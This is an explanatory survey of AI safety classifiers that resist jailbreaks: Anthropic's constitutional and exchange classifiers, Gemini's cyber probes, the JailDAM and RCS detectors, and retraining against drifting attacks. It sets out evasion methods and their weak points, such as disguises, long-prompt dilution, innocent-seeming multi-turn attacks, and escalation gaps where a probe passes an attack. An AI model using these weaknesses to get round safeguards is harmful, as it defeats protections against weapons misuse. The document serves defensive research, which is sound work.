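The system around a deployed classifier can make a successful shift rare, hard to achieve or short-lived. If attackers need weeks to find an input that works, get a poor answer from it and lose it at the next update, the operator may not need a classifier that withstands every shift. Four measures serve this purpose: broader training data, escalation to a stronger classifier, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and retraining after failures. The comparisons below show how well whole systems work. They do not isolate the effect of invariance, because nobody trained the same classifier on the same data with and without an invariance penalty.

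### Broader training data

The first generation of Anthropic's classifiers relied mainly on varied training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes buying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers of each kind. The researchers then translated, paraphrased and disguised these texts in ways that kept their meaning, and added attacks generated by another automated process.

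This supports premise 1, that the training environments vary in the cues that will shift. For example, writing every request both with and without a role-play opening stops the opening from predicting the label. The developer still has to anticipate which cues attackers will change. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers generally caught more attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate as the training set grew and as it included more kinds of disguise.

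In the main test of a first prototype, about 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a domain. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, a rate no operator could accept.

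Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and used smaller language models as classifiers. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, 86% of attacks succeeded without classifiers and less than 5% succeeded with them. The attacks included 5,681 that used disguises absent from the training data. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 19, or 0.38 percentage points. They rose more for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%.

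The figure of under 5% may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own attack dataset, subject to limits on false alarms. Also, the people who had attacked the prototype didn't attack the improved version. According to Anthropic's later summary of the first generation, participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

Partial protection can still hinder an attacker who needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues give an illustrative model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. If the project has ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The steps are not independent if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because a strategy that works for one question works for most of the others.

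### Using the conversation as evidence

The response classifier in the 2025 system never received the prompt, so its output was perfectly invariant to the prompt. Attackers exploited this in further tests.

If a classifier reads only the response, no amount of training will let it distinguish conversations that differ only in the prompt. Suppose the same response occurs in 1,000 conversations, and the prompt gives it a harmful meaning in 10 of them. The classifier must flag all 1,000 or none. This is the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues found in image classifiers.

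The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues also reads the prompt, so it can flag the 10 and pass the other 990. If it misses a disguised request in the prompt, it may still recognise it from the model's answer, which often makes clear what the user asked for. The researchers let the existing prompt classifier keep reading as the model wrote its response, rather than training a new one.

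The prompt contains both context cues and evidence of harm, so removing the whole prompt removes evidence the classifier needs. Reading the whole exchange therefore supports premise 3, that the representation is sufficient to recognise harm. This required 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers, but the share of ordinary traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.038%.

Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who uses a disguise to evade the classifier therefore gets less reliable help, much as hiding a cue had a drawback in the earlier toy example. The large difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy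 less.

### Escalation to a stronger classifier

In a two-stage system, false alarms at the first stage only cost computation, so the first threshold can be low. Cunningham and colleagues' final system uses an activation probe as the first stage. The probe passed about 5.5% of production traffic to a text classifier, and the system made its decision on those exchanges from a weighted sum of both scores:

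0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · text classifier score

For a month, the system scored real traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the escalated exchanges would have led to a refusal.

The probe has to score a response while the model is still writing it, although the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A standard loss would push it to treat the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at token t in proportion to

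exp(z̄ₜ / τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ is a constant. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get little weight, so it can score the beginning of an exchange as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight.

Like broader context, escalation supports premise 3, but it works by sending doubtful cases to a classifier that can extract more evidence from them. Combining the probe with a text classifier also helps. On recorded attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and the combination missed fewer attacks than either did alone. But an attack that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the second stage, so the whole system can't catch more attacks than the first stage passes on.

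The next table compares four systems. A severe failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost | Severe failures / attempts | Failures per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
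| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with text classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is much less certain because there were so few failures. If the first and last systems had the same true failure rate and all attempts were independent, the last system would have had at most one of the 14 failures about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different language models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between tests.

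No attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions in half the detail of an unprotected model, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly concludes that safeguards are improving but still have vulnerabilities.

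*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates cover each model's safeguards as a whole and assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested how far escalation and a better probe design could make up for missing training data. They trained probes to detect requests for cyberattacks in short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The tests also included much longer prompts, published jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. For ordinary traffic, they trained on data from one Google product and tested on data from another.

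Long prompts defeat a probe that averages over tokens. If a request has 100 tokens that each score 5 and all other tokens score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.0005 in a prompt of a million. An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but a million small weights can still drown out a few large ones. The researchers therefore designed the MultiMax probe, which adds up the highest token score found by each of several scoring rules, or "heads":

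score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the processed activation at token j and vₕ is the list of weights for head h.

MultiMax takes maximums over tokens, so adding harmless text cannot lower its score as long as the activations at the harmful tokens stay the same. This invariance to length is one-sided, because the extra text can still raise the score and cause false alarms. One version missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues prefer the rolling-window probe, which takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a single unusual token has less influence.

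They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the best ones. Starting from an attention probe, it arrived at designs similar to MultiMax. The main results were:

| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Published jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
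| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling-window probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

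Training on long prompts and using a better design solved the length problem about equally well, but training on long prompts took 22 times the resources. Neither solved the other problems. The rolling-window probe missed more than 40% of the rewritten attacks and a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such conversations.

The rewritten attacks were also a fairly weak test. Kramár and colleagues call this dataset "adaptive red teaming", but the final version contains only one rewrite of each attack. An earlier version that used feedback from failed attempts wasn't significantly more effective. They say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that do adapt to the defence.

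In their combined system, the probe classifies a prompt alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt also did better than Flash. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the reduction in cost is more certain than the improvement in accuracy. As in Anthropic's system, the language model can't catch attacks that the probe confidently passes.

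People who work in security are the most likely to trigger false alarms. The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7% of short, legitimate security requests and 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. Flash flagged 0.3%, 14.1% and 19.7% of the same three groups. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now used in Gemini.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

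A classifier can also flag inputs because they are unfamiliar. This can alert the operator that the relation between the retained features and harm may no longer hold, though it doesn't make premise 4 true. It also flags harmless users who do something new.

A detector that learns only from harmless data can raise many false alarms on unfamiliar harmless inputs. JailDAM, a detector for vision-language models (which accept images as well as text), learns a model of harmless inputs and flags whatever fits it badly. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested it on unfamiliar kinds of harmless data, including questions about medical images. The share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57%, and its AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.71. It still caught about 95% of attacks, so the main problem was that it flagged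 harmless inputs because they were unfamiliar.

Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS) compares each input with known attacks as well as with known harmless inputs. It works in three steps:

1. Choose a layer of the model where harmful and harmless prompts are well separated, using pairs of prompts that are otherwise nearly identical.
2. Train a small network to compress the activations at the last token into 256 numbers. Its loss pulls inputs from the same dataset together, pushes different datasets apart and separates the average harmful input from the average harmless one.
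3. Compute the distance to known harmless inputs minus the distance to known attacks. A high score means that the input is closer to the attacks.

One version of the score measures the distance to the 50th-nearest example of each class. The other models each dataset as a cluster and measures the distance to the nearest harmless cluster and the nearest harmful one.

Suppose a medical question is at a distance of 8 from the nearest harmless cluster and 10 from the nearest harmful one. A detector that uses only the first distance, with a limit of 5, would flag the question. RCS gives it a score of 8 − 10 = −2, which counts as harmless if the threshold is 0.

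The second step is the opposite of domain-adversarial training, because it makes the dataset easier to identify from the representation. Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed this part of the loss, which shows that a detector can benefit from keeping context. A harmless dataset that differs from all the others can have its own cluster instead of having to resemble them. The result doesn't show that invariance would fail here, since the researchers didn't compare RCS with an invariant version.

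In the main test, the detectors trained on two families of attacks from a large collection and then faced a third. The test mixed these attacks with other data, and about half of the inputs were harmless. For RCS, the table gives averages over 20 training runs at the layer with the highest accuracy:

| Detector | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, harmless data only | 70.6% | 27.1% | 0.789 |
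| JailDAM with a second model for attacks | 93.4% | 24.4% | 0.915 |
| RCS with nearest neighbours, LLaVA | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
| RCS with clusters, LLaVA | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |
| RCS with nearest neighbours, Qwen2.5-VL | 96.1% | 17.8% | 0.963 |
| RCS with clusters, Qwen2.5-VL | 98.2% | 24.2% | 0.981 |

Adding examples of attacks to JailDAM raised its AUC by 12.6 points without RCS's representation, which means that much of the improvement came from the comparison with attacks. The false-alarm rates are still too high to justify refusing flagged requests, because harmful requests are so rare in real traffic that nearly all the flagged ones would be harmless. The developers suggest a stricter threshold and expect the catch rate to stay high because the AUC is close to 0.99, but a high AUC doesn't guarantee a high catch rate at a strict threshold.

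RCS assumes that new attacks resemble known attacks more than they resemble known harmless inputs, which is another form of premise 4. This assumption failed for multi-turn attacks that begin innocently. Both versions of RCS failed to detect these attacks when the training data contained no examples of them. Adding five to ten examples greatly improved detection and had little effect on performance on the original datasets. RCS therefore distinguishes known kinds of attack from new harmless inputs fairly well, but it can still miss a new kind of attack until someone labels a few examples.

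Operators can also monitor traffic as a whole for new kinds of attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that raises an alarm when the distribution of incoming attacks has changed enough to justify escalation or recalibration, while another classifier continues to screen individual prompts. The alarm does not cause any user to be refused. But the detector tests the traffic repeatedly, so false alarms accumulate. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, one would occur every 100 days on average. A single careful attacker may also send too few requests to change the distribution noticeably.

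### Retraining after failures

Retraining on new attacks restores premise 1 after it has failed. Premise 4 then only has to hold until the next update. How much this helps depends on how quickly the operator notices a failure and whether an attacker can do serious harm before then. *Rapid Response* (2024) studies defences that learn from a few examples of each new attack, and measures how well they work against unseen variants and how often they refuse harmless requests. It assumes that the operator can later recognise harmful answers that it failed to stop.

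Labelling all traffic by hand would be too expensive. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) therefore compares a classifier that never changes with two that retrain every week, one on correct labels for all new samples and the other on labels from the previous week's classifier. The classifier's own labels were almost identical to the correct ones, and retraining on them counteracted the drift in attacks. Monthly retraining also worked.

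Self-labelling succeeded because universal jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's classifier still recognised most of the new ones. It can fail if attackers change suddenly. For example, when they delete every role-play opening, the toy filter labels all their requests harmless, and retraining on those labels wouldn't change its rule. An operator therefore needs labels from a source other than the classifier, such as misuse reports or human review of a sample.

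Developers can do some classifier maintenance without harm labels. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that stay the same when developers update the underlying language model. The updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold but had little effect on AUC. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. However, *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated prompts may give a very different false-alarm rate on real chatbot traffic.

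Rapid updates can increase false positives, because a classifier trained on a new attack may also flag harmless requests that resemble it. After complaints about Claude Fable 5's restrictions on AI development work, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

An operator can reduce the harm of each false alarm by responding more mildly to flagged queries. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a query, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced how often biology queries were switched to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. This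 clearly helps users with harmless requests, but the drop alone doesn't show whether the new safeguards also miss more harmful ones.
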